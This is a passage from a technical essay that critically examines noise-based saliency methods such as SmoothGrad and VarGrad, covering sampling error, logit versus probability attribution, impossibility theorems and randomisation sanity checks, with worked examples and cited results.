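The symmetry argument is about averages over all possible noise. With a finite number of copies, two features that the model treats alike get different values by chance. VarGrad measures this error for SmoothGrad, but it is itself an estimate. If the gradients are roughly normally distributed, the relative error of an estimated variance is about

√(2/(n − 1))

If the gradients are normally distributed across noisy copies of the input, the relative standard error of a pixel's VarGrad estimate is 20% with the 50 copies that Seo and colleagues used, 38% with Hooker and colleagues' 15, and 71% with Captum's default of 5. Reducing it to 5% takes about 800 copies. With 15 copies, if two pixels have the same true VarGrad and their gradients vary independently, one estimate will be more than 40% larger than the other about half the time.

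The formula is too optimistic for ReLU networks near inputs where units rarely switch. If a unit is two noise standard deviations from its kink, each copy has a 2.3% chance of switching it. With 50 copies, there is a 32% chance that none switches it, which makes the estimated VarGrad exactly zero. With 15 copies, that chance is 71%. When at least one of the 15 does switch it, the estimate is usually far too high, because a single switch gives an estimated rate of 6.7%. A VarGrad map made from few copies can therefore have scattered bright pixels that move when the seed changes.

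### Noisy inputs as unfamiliar inputs

Even with identical noise and unlimited copies, the ranking shows only how the model behaves on noisy inputs. It explains the original prediction only if the model handles those inputs in much the same way as the original. Training on clean photographs does not require a network to learn sensible gradients for noisy ones.

Calling the noisy copies a "neighbourhood" also overstates how close they are to the original. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, a noisy copy lies σ√d, or about 58, from the original. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.1, so no copy is nearly clean. SmoothGrad averages gradients over a thin shell of equally grainy images and never samples the space between the shell and the photograph.

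*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) found that at the recommended noise level of 10–20%, many noisy copies of an image cross the decision boundary and classification accuracy drops significantly. A SmoothGrad map for "gazelle" can therefore include gradients from images the network no longer classifies as gazelles. Bykov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad works because these copies pick up a signal from the steepest part of the boundary. That explanation is more plausible for probabilities than for logits. In a two-class model, a probability changes fastest where the classes are tied and barely changes where the model is confident, but a logit has no such reason to be steeper at the boundary.

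In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) focus on a narrower fault. Adding noise to a nearly white pixel often makes it brighter than white, a value no image file contains. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, with σ at 20% of the input range. On average, 12.62% of the pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image was affected.

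The second result was inevitable. Even a pixel exactly in the middle of the range has a 1.2% chance of leaving it, so any photograph of that size would have at least 1,800 out-of-range values per copy on average. Zhou and colleagues call the first result the proportion of "inherent noise" in a saliency map, but they counted input values, and the count doesn't measure how much those values change the map.

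Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearest end of the range) / k

where k depends on the chosen confidence level and is about 2.24 at their recommended 95%. (The formula is stricter than that label, since it lets at most 2.5% of a pixel's values leave the range.) On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045, and pure black or white gets none.

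AdaptGrad keeps most values valid but no longer gives every pixel the same noise. In a photograph of a black dog against a grey wall, the wall gets much more noise than the dog, so brightness affects how the method blurs the model. Computing output variance with these noise levels would give every pure black or white pixel a score of zero, however much the network relied on it. AdaptGrad avoids that error because it averages gradients. But because σ changes with the input x, the maps of two photographs are gradients of different blurred models.

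AdaptGrad also uses less noise overall, which makes it hard to tell why its maps differ from SmoothGrad's. On the MNIST handwritten digits, where most pixels are pure black, AdaptGrad adds almost no noise and returns nearly the plain gradient. Zhou and colleagues ran two of their four tests on MNIST, including the consistency test, on which no smoothing scored better than every version of SmoothGrad in the kernel comparison. The other two tests measure a map's sparsity and entropy, which don't depend on whether the map is right about the model.

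*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* has a rule with a similar aim that uses the same σ for every pixel. It sets σ so that 90% or 95% of the noise is smaller in magnitude than the gap between the dataset's mean and its maximum. For photographs with a mean of about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, σ is roughly 0.28 to 0.33, well above the usual 0.1 to 0.2. The rule would keep an average pixel in range most of the time, but many pixels are far from average and would go out of range more often.

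Staying in range is a weak requirement. Clipping every noisy value to the nearest valid one would reduce the share of out-of-range values from 12.62% to zero, but the image would still be grainy and unlike anything in the training set.

### Setting the noise by the model's behaviour

A better standard might be whether the model still works under the noise. Three methods apply versions of this standard, each to a different kind of perturbation.

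NoiseGrad perturbs the network instead of the photograph. It multiplies every weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, computes the gradient, and averages the gradients over many perturbed networks. Bykov and colleagues choose the noise level at which the network's accuracy loses about 5% of its advantage over chance. With ten classes and an original accuracy of 90%, accuracy would fall to 86%. Users can measure this drop for their own network, but they can only judge by eye how clean a map looks.

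They tested the methods on digits pasted onto random background photographs, so that only the digit could be evidence for the class:

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| Both combined | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

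Faithfulness here is the correlation between the attributions of 32 randomly chosen pixels and the change in score when those pixels turn black. NoiseGrad beat SmoothGrad on all three measures, but only slightly on the first two. The 5% rule is also not independent of the results, because Bykov and colleagues recommended it after finding that localisation on the same kind of images improved up to a 5% drop and then worsened.

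NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights, doesn't guarantee a zero map for a constant model. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the next unit subtracts one from the other and applies a ReLU. The output is always zero. With weight noise of 0.1, the two hidden units no longer cancel exactly, the final ReLU sets negative differences to zero, and the average gradient at a positive input is about 0.08. Averaging over more noisy copies of the model doesn't remove this gradient, so the map shows an effect of the feature that the model doesn't have. Critics attribute this fault to noise-based methods in general, but noise on the input can't cause it because it leaves the model unchanged.

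*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard to language models. The features are tokens, the words or word pieces that a model reads, and the method adds noise to their embeddings. For each token, it searches for the largest noise that leaves the model's predicted next token unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these limits, adds noise of that size to every token, one at a time, and records the drop in the predicted token's probability rather than a gradient. In principle, none of these perturbations changes the prediction.

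The faithfulness score is the logarithm of the ratio between a method's result and that of a random attribution. Averaged over six models, Noiser scored 1.81 on a set of factual prompts, while the best of nine other methods scored 0.59. It scored 5.07 against 3.01 on sentences with long-range word relations, and 5.58 against 3.67 on biographies. The comparison may favour Noiser somewhat, because the score comes from randomly masking parts of the embeddings, which resembles Noiser's own procedure.

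The score also varied with the noise level. It was 1.09 with the noise scale fixed at 1, 1.17 when each token received noise at its own limit, and 1.72 with one modest level based on the size of the embeddings. Individual limits probably did poorly because pushing every token to the point where the prediction is about to change makes the drops in probability similar for important and unimportant tokens.

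A perturbed embedding can leave the prediction unchanged and still be unrealistic, because it matches no word. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) comes closer to realistic inputs by adding small rotations to the Gaussian noise. It explains vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and often produce maps with a visible grid. DAVE rotates the image, computes an attribution, rotates the attribution back, and averages 50 such results. It limits rotations to 20 degrees either way because the model's output probabilities changed little within that range. The assumption that inputs are familiar to the model is easier to defend for slightly tilted photographs than for very grainy ones.

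Rotation also moves pixels farther the farther they are from the centre. At 20 degrees, a pixel near the edge of a 224-pixel image moves by about 39 pixels, but one 10 pixels from the centre moves by only 3.5. The patches are 16 pixels wide, so the averaging should remove the grid less thoroughly near the centre, where the object often is.

On a standard vision transformer, the top of DAVE's map fell within the correct region 60.2% of the time, compared with 34.3% for SmoothGrad and 32.7% for the plain gradient multiplied by the input, so Gaussian noise alone added very little. But we can't credit the rest of the gain to the rotations, because DAVE also changes what it averages. It treats the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others, as if they didn't change with the input.

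## Explaining a score and explaining a decision

A classifier's decision depends on how its class scores compare, but a noise-based map usually describes only one score. Suppose the class in the running example is A, and a second class, B, has a logit of 1.5 for every input. At x = (1, 1, 1), A's logit is S = 2x₁ + x₂² = 3, so the classifier chooses A by a margin of 1.5.

### Three meanings of "explain the decision"

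Someone who asks why the classifier chose A may want to know how sensitive A's score is to small changes in each feature. The saliency map gives (2, 2, 0), and SmoothGrad gives the average slope over a wider range. SmoothGrad-Squared and output variance measure the size of the effect but not its direction. VarGrad doesn't measure sensitivity, since it assigns zero to x₁.

They may instead want to know how much each feature contributed compared with a baseline input. With a baseline of all zeros, the score rises from 0 to 3, and Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. No noise-based statistic divides up this difference of 3. The SmoothGrad values here add up to 4, and VARSHAP divides up the score's variance instead.

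Or they may want to know what would change the decision. A wins as long as 2x₁ + x₂² is above 1.5, so lowering x₁ below 0.25 makes B win. Changing x₂ alone can't, because x₂² is never negative and 2x₁ is 2, which is already above 1.5. Yet SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and output variance all give x₂ at least as high a value as x₁. These values describe S correctly, but they would be the same if B's logit were −100 and no small change could make B win.

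SmoothGrad can help with this question if the margin is close to linear. Dividing the margin by a feature's slope estimates how far the feature would have to fall. Here the estimate is 1.5/2 = 0.75 for both features, which is exactly right for x₁ but wrong for x₂.

A more direct approach is to use the decision itself as the score, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. This score is a step function, like the decision tree with a single split, so all three gradient statistics are blank but output variance still works. With σ = 0.5, B wins on about 10% of the noisy copies. The output variance of the decision is about 0.08 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂, so x₁ ranks above x₂, the reverse of their order for S. But if the classifier is so confident that no noisy copy changes the class, the output variance map is blank too.

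### Adding the same function to every logit

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) makes a more general argument, in four steps, against reading a logit's map as an explanation of a decision.

1. Softmax computes the probability of class c as exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ), where the S's are logits.
2. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(h(x)), which cancels. Every probability stays the same at every input, and so does every decision.
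3. The gradient of every logit nevertheless changes by ∇h(x).
4. Since h can be any differentiable function, a suitable h can turn a logit's saliency map at x into any map whatsoever.

Two classifiers can therefore agree on every probability but have completely different logit maps. The usual training loss doesn't distinguish them either, because it is the negative log probability of the correct class.

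In the running example, let h = 5x₃ − 2x₁. A's logit becomes x₂² + 5x₃, and its SmoothGrad map changes from (2, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 5). The new map ranks x₃ highest, although x₃ affects no probability, and assigns zero to x₁, the only feature that can change the decision by itself.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier. It adds the same quantity, computed from the activations of one of the network's layers, to every logit. It then uses Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients, to locate a soccer ball. The change strongly distorts the heatmaps made from logits but does not affect those made from probabilities.

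Srinivas and Fleuret go too far in concluding that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", because a logit's gradient still correctly describes that logit in that network. Their argument shows only that the decisions don't determine the gradient, so someone who uses it to explain a decision needs a further reason to think the two are connected. The probabilities also don't rule out a large or misleading h, but the argument doesn't show that trained networks contain one.

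The effect on noise-based methods depends on the shape of h. Adding a linear h to a score shifts SmoothGrad by a constant and leaves VarGrad unchanged. In the example above, VarGrad is (0, 1, 0) before and after adding h. Some nonlinear choices of h reverse this apparent advantage for VarGrad.

Let h be the ripple from the earlier examples, 0.01 sin(100x₃), and let σ = 0.1. With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad averages out the ripple's gradient, cos(100x₃), and stays at (2, 2, 0). But the variance of a cosine over many cycles is 0.5, so VarGrad changes from (0, 0.04, 0) to (0, 0.04, 0.5). VarGrad now ranks x₃ first, with a score more than 12 times the next highest, even though x₃ affects no probability. In general, a feature's VarGrad score rises by 0.5 only if h's gradient is uncorrelated with the rest of the feature's gradient across the noisy copies. Otherwise, the score also changes by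 twice their covariance.

### Logits, margins and probabilities

The obvious reply is to attribute a score from which h cancels. The margin, S_A − S_B, is one, and the log probability is another. The gradient of class c's log probability is

∇log p_c = Σₖ pₖ ∇(S_c − Sₖ)

This is an average of the gradients of c's margins over the other classes, with each margin weighted by the other class's probability. Using the probabilities themselves also works, as the Grad-CAM experiment shows.

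These scores all solve the problem of the shift, but they produce different maps. In a two-class classifier with linear logits, the margin is m = w·x + b and the probability p of class A is the logistic function of m. At any input, the gradient of the margin is w, that of the log probability is (1 − p)w, and that of the probability is p(1 − p)w. Saliency maps of the three scores therefore rank the features in the same order, as do SmoothGrad maps.

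For VarGrad, the choice of score decides whether there is a map at all. The margin has the same gradient everywhere, so its VarGrad is zero for every feature. The probability is a curved function of one weighted sum, so its VarGrad ranks the features by squared weight. For small noise,

VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² wᵢ² ‖w‖² [p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)]²

The bracket is zero at p = 0.5, which is exactly the decision boundary. The logistic curve is steepest there, and at its steepest point its slope is momentarily constant. VarGrad itself doesn't quite vanish, because the noise also reaches places where the slope is lower, but it becomes very small. With w = (3, 1, 0) and σ = 0.1, the VarGrad values for x₁ are:

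| Score | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.79 | at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.0006 | 0.0075 | 0.0001 |
| Log probability | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

The values for x₂ are a ninth of these. The classifier's weights are the same for every input, but someone comparing inputs using the probability would conclude that x₁ matters most when the classifier is about 79% sure. Using the log probability, they would conclude that x₁ matters more when the classifier is undecided.

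This also affects the claim that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. Seo and colleagues take S after softmax, so their claim is about a probability. In a two-class ReLU network, the margin is linear within each piece. If the noise rarely crosses a kink, the formula above applies with the margin's local gradient in place of w, and VarGrad ranks the features by the square of their saliency values. VarGrad can therefore be closely related to the saliency map when the score is a probability. The same argument does not establish this connection for a logit, because its VarGrad would be close to zero.

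Hooker and colleagues write that they took gradients of the "output activation of interest", which could be a logit or a probability. They found that a VarGrad ranking beats a random one, and the squared gradient that softmax introduces may explain part of that result, but only if they used probabilities.

Even an attribution map of the margin can change when the decision doesn't. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, fast ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient a lot, and the same is true of the margin. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x₃) to A's logit alone can change the decision only where the margin is already below 0.01, yet it adds 0.5 to the margin's VarGrad for x₃.

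The decisions do not determine the margin either. Multiplying both logits in the running example by 1 + x₃² changes no decision, because the factor is always positive, but it changes the gradient of the margin at (1, 1, 1) from (2, 2, 0) to (4, 4, 3). The new value for x₃ correctly explains confidence, since raising x₃ now makes the classifier more confident in A, but it does not explain why the classifier chose A. This kind of rescaling leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged only on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

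People also use logits for a practical reason. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, note that softmax is flat in the regions that matter, which causes numerical problems. At p = 0.999, the probability's gradient is about a thousandth of the margin's. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about the loss, whose gradient, unlike the margin's, is so small for confident predictions that random effects of training can dominate it.

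### More than two classes

With many classes, a margin requires choosing a rival class. A map that helps explain why a model chose gazelle over antelope may be useless for explaining why it chose gazelle over bus. With SmoothGrad, each comparison takes little computation, because subtracting the antelope map from the gazelle map gives the margin's map, provided both use the same noise draws. VarGrad needs the margin's gradient at each noisy copy of the input, because the margin's map cannot be calculated from the two classes' separate VarGrad maps.

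Walter and colleagues instead compare classes at each pixel, using a framework called VAR (short for "Visualizing Actually Relevant features", not variance). It computes an attribution map for every class in a chosen set, then applies softmax across the classes at each pixel to give each class a share of that pixel. Where a class's share exceeds an equal split by at least 0.01, VAR weights the original map's value by that share. It sets all other values to zero. The set can consist of classes the user cares about, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or just the most and least probable classes.

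They tested the framework on 12,500 grids of four ImageNet photographs. A good map for one class should stay within that class's quadrant. On ResNet50, the share of attribution in the correct quadrant rose from 0.35 to 0.89 for Guided Backpropagation, a method that blocks negative gradients, and from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients. A uniform map would score 0.25. The test suits the framework because the comparison set was exactly the four classes in the grid. On ordinary photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, the average gain across five methods was only 0.04.

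They also restored pixels in order of importance and tracked the network's confidence. In this test, Grad-CAM's score improved from 0.73 to 0.74 on ResNet50 but worsened from 0.54 to 0.51 on a vision transformer. So the comparison clearly helps separate objects of different classes, but there is little sign that it better identifies the pixels a network relies on.

The five methods did not include SmoothGrad or VarGrad. Applying the comparison to VarGrad would correctly remove a ripple shared by all logits, since every class would get the same share of that pixel. But it could also remove the evidence for a decision. If one logit is x² and the other is −x², both have a VarGrad of 4σ², so the comparison would discard x, the only feature that separates the classes.

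### Do logits contain a model of the data?

Saliency maps of trained networks often show recognisable objects, which is surprising if a logit's gradient could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret attribute this to logits implicitly modelling what images of each class look like.

We can treat exp(S_c(x)), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of image x and class c. Bayes' rule then recovers the softmax probabilities, so every softmax classifier has such a density, even if it wasn't trained to model one. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit for class c is the gradient of the log density of images in that class. Adding h to every logit changes how likely each image is overall but not its class probabilities.

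They hypothesize that saliency maps look sensible when this implicit density is close to the real distribution of images. If they are right, the SmoothGrad map for the gazelle logit would show what makes an image more typical of gazelle photographs, including features that many other animals share. This would also weaken tests that shuffle the training labels, since the photographs stay the same.

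To test the hypothesis, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network was ordinary. A second had an added penalty, called score matching, that brings the implicit density closer to the data. A third had a penalty with the opposite effect, and a fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then started from random inputs, changed them to raise a class's logit, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the class:

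| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty also had clearer saliency maps, and the network trained against score matching had the noisiest. When the researchers replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value, the networks with clearer maps kept more of their accuracy.

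The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler explanation that smoother networks have clearer maps regardless of how well they model images. Score matching penalises large gradients, and the gradient penalty alone produced more recognisable images without any attempt to model the data. The opposite penalty rewarded a form of curvature. The ordinary network is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, since its implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones.

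Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace, but measured only the ordinary network's accuracy. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. If another network's map predicts a network's behaviour better than its own map does, a map's score on this test must depend on information about the images as well as about the network.

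They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation or, failing that, recommend using them only with networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties. But retraining an existing network would change the network that someone has to explain. Switching from the logit to the margin is easier and removes the shared h exactly.

### An impossibility theorem and what it covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can be no better than guessing at questions such as "would raising this feature raise the score?". The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the score at x and the average score over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever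 the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem also requires that the baseline have some probability of lying outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second condition. Under these conditions, no test that uses only the feature's attribution can have a true positive rate above its false positive rate when judged by the worst cases in the model class.

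A model with one feature shows why. Let S(t) = t between −0.5 and 0.5, and let it return linearly to zero at t = −1 and t = 1. For the input x = 0 and a baseline of 1, a complete method must give the feature S(0) − S(1) = 0. It must also give zero for −S, which falls near x where S rises, so the attribution can't show whether the score rises or falls near x.

The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, doesn't make a method useful for these questions. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, which is that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

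It does not cover the noise-based statistics, because SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and output variance are all linear in this sense but none is complete. For the score w·x, the average score over noise centred on x equals the score at x, so complete values would add up to zero, but the SmoothGrad values add up to the sum of the weights.

These methods can still be unreliable even though the theorem doesn't cover them. Under uniform noise between −1 and 1, SmoothGrad depends only on the function's values at the two ends of the interval, so it is zero for both S and −S in the example above. With Gaussian noise, it is also zero for both if the function returns more steeply outside the central interval. SmoothGrad can therefore fail in the same way when the question is about a smaller neighbourhood than the noise covers. The plain gradient is 1 for S and −1 for −S, and Bilodeau and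 colleagues prove that it can always detect whether a feature matters for a small enough change.

The other three statistics can't show direction even for a linear model, and VarGrad can't show whether a feature matters there either.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, but not VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared, on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each feature, they raised and lowered its value by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after increases than after decreases. They also recorded how much the output varied, a one-feature version of output variance. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. SmoothGrad, LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods performed about as well as guessing.

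The noise may have been too wide for the image questions. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.1, so σ is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pixels changed by at most 0.1. The width of the noise can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient did no better. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular models were closer to linear.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing importance to groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model. One such question is whether a 5% change in any of ten watermark pixels can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such an effect over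 90% of the time with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few pixels but not for mapping a whole photograph.

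## Tests that change the model or the noise

If a map explains a model, changing the model should usually change the map. Researchers can test this by deliberately damaging a network and computing the map again. They don't need to know which pixels mattered, which helps explain why people still use the test eight years after its introduction. But a map can also change because of its own noise, and it would still pass the usual version of the test.

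### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test by randomising a trained network from the output layer down. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact to find out which layers a map depends on.

They ran the label test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing, and compared networks trained on shuffled labels with networks trained on true labels. A network that has memorised shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images.

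They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels in each map and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- The same correlation on absolute values ignores whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.
- SSIM compares the means, variances and covariances of matching patches.
- The HOG measure correlates summaries of the edge directions in each part of the two maps.

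To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure Gaussian noise. All four average similarities were within 0.002 of zero. A high similarity is therefore unlikely to be chance, but pure noise also gets the score that the test treats as ideal.

The plain gradient passed the weight test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. In the label test, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps both changed substantially. Adebayo and colleagues report these results in words and plots, not numbers. They define VarGrad and plot some of its maps in the appendix, but draw no conclusion about it. The paper therefore provides evidence about the gradient, less about SmoothGrad, and very little about VarGrad.

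The label test also needs a control, such as a second network trained on the true labels from a new random start. Even with smoothing, the maps from Ye and Farnia's separately trained ImageNet networks differed in nearly four fifths of their top pixels. If maps differ this much between two networks trained on true labels, they will also differ between one of those networks and one that memorised random labels, so low similarity in the label test doesn't show that the labels caused the difference.

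### Signs and shared zeros

The workshop paper that introduced VarGrad had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. Using 200 test images per dataset, Adebayo and colleagues reported that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first, then stayed roughly level while they randomised the middle of the network. They suspected that a network's architecture picks out low-level image structure even without training. The workshop paper also gives no separate result for VarGrad.

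In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis. They examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST and didn't claim that the method was trustworthy.

One choice was to use a black image as the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation whatever the networks compute. If two maps share zeros at half of their pixels and have random positive values elsewhere, their correlation is already above 0.8.

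The other choice was taking absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0 as they randomised the weights. When they took absolute values and used only the nonzero pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. To explain this, they multiplied an image by two unrelated random gradients. The absolute values of the results correlated at 0.424 because both contained the same image. This method therefore gives a similarity of about 0.4 even when the gradients are unrelated, so that score does not show that any of the learned weights survived.

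Later in 2018, *Sanity Checks* included correlations for both signed and absolute attribution values. For Integrated Gradients, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map.

Keeping the signs creates a different problem. Suppose the output layer's new weights come from a distribution centred on zero. A set of weights and its negative are then equally likely, and switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every logit gradient. For every random network whose map correlates with the original at 0.8, there is an equally likely one at −0.8. The average correlation is therefore zero even if the pattern of bright pixels never changes. This applies to the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so an average signed correlation of zero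 does not count in favour of any of them. Averaging the absolute values of the correlations avoids the cancellation.

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared maps have no negative values to cancel positive ones, which makes the test harder for these methods. Their maps also have some baseline similarity, even between unrelated models. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a tiny network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across an image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. If the filter is random and there are no bias terms, every ReLU's input is exactly zero where the image is black, so noise switches it on half the time. In an evenly bright area, most random filters put the inputs several noise standard deviations from zero, so the ReLUs rarely switch. VarGrad therefore highlights the black background for almost any filter, and two random networks would get similar maps because of the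 image.

Comparing the size of VarGrad maps is no safer than comparing their patterns. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) applies the randomisation tests to the spread of an explanation, which is close to what VarGrad measures. According to the paper, the spread should increase as more layers are randomised. But dividing a model's score by 10 divides its VarGrad by 100, so a network with small random weights can have a much fainter VarGrad map than the trained one. VarGrad could therefore decrease even if nothing is wrong with the method. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they ignore scale.

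### Faithful maps that barely change

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that two kinds of test give conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation. It does badly on tests that randomize the model's weights. But when they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each ImageNet picture with blurred copies, its ranking predicted the trained network's behaviour better than the rankings from the gradient and Integrated Gradients did.

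Part of their explanation is that randomising a network from the top leaves much of it unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the score can't depend on the grass, whatever the weights above them. A faithful map must therefore give the grass a low value both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with the originals. The network was still computing much the same function, so a large change in the attribution map would have been wrong.

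Strongly active units are also likely to keep their influence when the weights are randomized. For example, two groups of equal size might both get random weights, with activations in one group ten times as large as in the other. Under the distribution in Binder and colleagues' theorem, if the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer therefore tend to stay bright in the map.

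They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have some effect on the map, not to rank methods that pass. That advice has been hard to follow. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and calls it a complementary diagnostic, but still describes the setting with the lowest similarity as performing best.

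Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should highlight it because it determines the label. The two maps then agree even though the method is working properly.

To show this, they trained a network to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. On ordinary digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, although the method had failed the original test on the same kind of image. They judged the maps by eye, but the example shows that failing the test on one task isn't enough to reject a method.

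### Noisy maps that pass

For noise-based methods, the worst fault of weight-randomization tests is that a map dominated by sampling error passes them. Such a map changes whenever anything changes, including the weights.

Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for SSIM. If the covariance between patches can't be negative, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and random maps easily meet this condition. They add that several other similarity measures share this weakness. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) summarises the objection as covering Spearman correlation too. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would get a nearly perfect result with either measure.

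SmoothGrad with few copies lies somewhere between such a method and a noiseless map. An old formula from psychological testing, the correction for attenuation, shows how much difference this makes. Let r be the correlation between two maps of the same network made with different seeds. If the sampling errors of the trained and randomised networks' maps are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_trained × r_randomised)

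where the true correlation is the one that unlimited copies would give. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and roughly right for rank correlations.

Here is an invented example. A SmoothGrad map almost ignores the weights, so its true correlation with the randomised network's map is 0.9. For both networks, the variance of the gradient across copies is 20 times the variance of the true map across pixels. The formula gives:

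| Copies n | Same network, new seed | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

With five copies, Captum's default, the new-seed column shows that changing only the seed produces a very different map. The last column alone therefore can't show that the map depends heavily on the weights.

If both networks get the same noise draws, an unchanged network produces an unchanged map, so any difference between the maps must come from the weights. But each map's sampling error depends on how that network's gradient responds to the draws, and a random network responds differently. Changing the weights can therefore change the sampling error while leaving the underlying map almost untouched. Ruling this out requires more noisy copies of the input.

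Sampling error doesn't affect the three gradient statistics equally. In another invented example, every pixel's gradient averages zero across copies, and the true VarGrad values have a standard deviation across pixels equal to their mean. With 15 copies and normally distributed gradients, two SmoothGrad maps of the same network would be unrelated, but two VarGrad maps would correlate at about 0.78. SmoothGrad would then look more sensitive to the weights than VarGrad only because it contained more error.

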